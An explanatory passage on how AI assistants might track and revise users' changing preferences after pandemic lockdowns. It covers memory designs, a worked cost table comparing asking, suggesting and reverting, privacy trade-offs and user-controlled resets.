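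Some newer memory systems record more than the latest preference. *TransMem* (2026) stores each change as a separate record beside the ordinary memories, so the earlier preference remains available. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores each belief about the user with its evidence, scope and status, and it outperformed the other memory systems in the comparison on two tests. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), an assistant that kept a running summary and crossed out stale food preferences scored 0.18 higher on reward than one that retrieved old records, but the comparison covered one simulated user and 20 tasks.

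If a user tells an assistant "no restaurants while infections are high", a good way to store the instruction is with its date, reason and condition, so that the assistant can review it when infections fall. Storing only "dislikes restaurants" would treat the change as lasting.

### Acting before the answer is known

We can compare some policies using the losses from the beginning of this section. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the woman's change is lasting. Asking whether she wants to eat out again takes 1 point of her attention, and one time in five her answer is a poor guide to what she would enjoy. Suggesting a particular dinner on Friday, without booking it, takes half a point. Her response to the suggestion is misleading only one time in ten, assuming people judge a real invitation better than a general question. A misleading response has the same consequences as the assistant's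 own error. The last column applies if she has a serious lung disease, which raises the loss from each unwanted booking from 3 points to 30.

| Policy | Expected cost | Expected cost with lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lockdown setting | 10 | 10 |
| Return to weekly bookings | 3 | 30 |
| Ask once and follow the answer | 3.6 | 9 |
| Suggest one dinner and follow the response | 1.8 | 4.5 |

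The suggestion does best in both columns because it takes little effort, is easy to refuse and is informative under either explanation. The figures are invented, and the ranking would change if people's responses were less reliable. Returning to the old routine is nearly as good for a healthy person but the worst choice for an ill one, so a company shouldn't use the same default for everyone. Repeated suggestions can also become pressure, the kind of influence that worries Carroll and colleagues.

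If an AI assistant replaced a user's 2019 preferences with those of 2020, it no longer has a record of the restaurants and friends she liked earlier, which it needs to suggest the right dinner. Keeping both profiles lets the assistant use either one, but requires storing more personal information for longer. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that memory systems have to balance fast adaptation against preserving long-term traits, and that privacy concerns call for memory that users can control.

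Some actions can't be tried and then undone. Suppose a user asks her AI assistant during a lockdown to give up her place at a tennis club with a five-year waiting list. A mistake will have serious consequences whether she has lost interest in tennis or is only reacting to the lockdown. The assistant could ask the club whether she can suspend her membership, and tell her the answer before it acts. If she still wants to leave, it should do as she says, because refusing would mean deciding for her that her preference hasn't really changed.

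People can also correct a system themselves. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, assistants did fairly well at following users' instructions to show more or less of a topic for up to a week, scoring 73 to 78 out of 100. They scored 25 to 35 when they had to rank posts without instructions. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of instructions alone.

A reset button would help users whose recommendations are still shaped by what a site showed them in a crisis. It would be more useful if it let them set aside data from a chosen period, such as March 2020 to June 2021, and restore it later if they miss it. Deleting their whole history would remove evidence of their preferences from 2019 as well as 2020.
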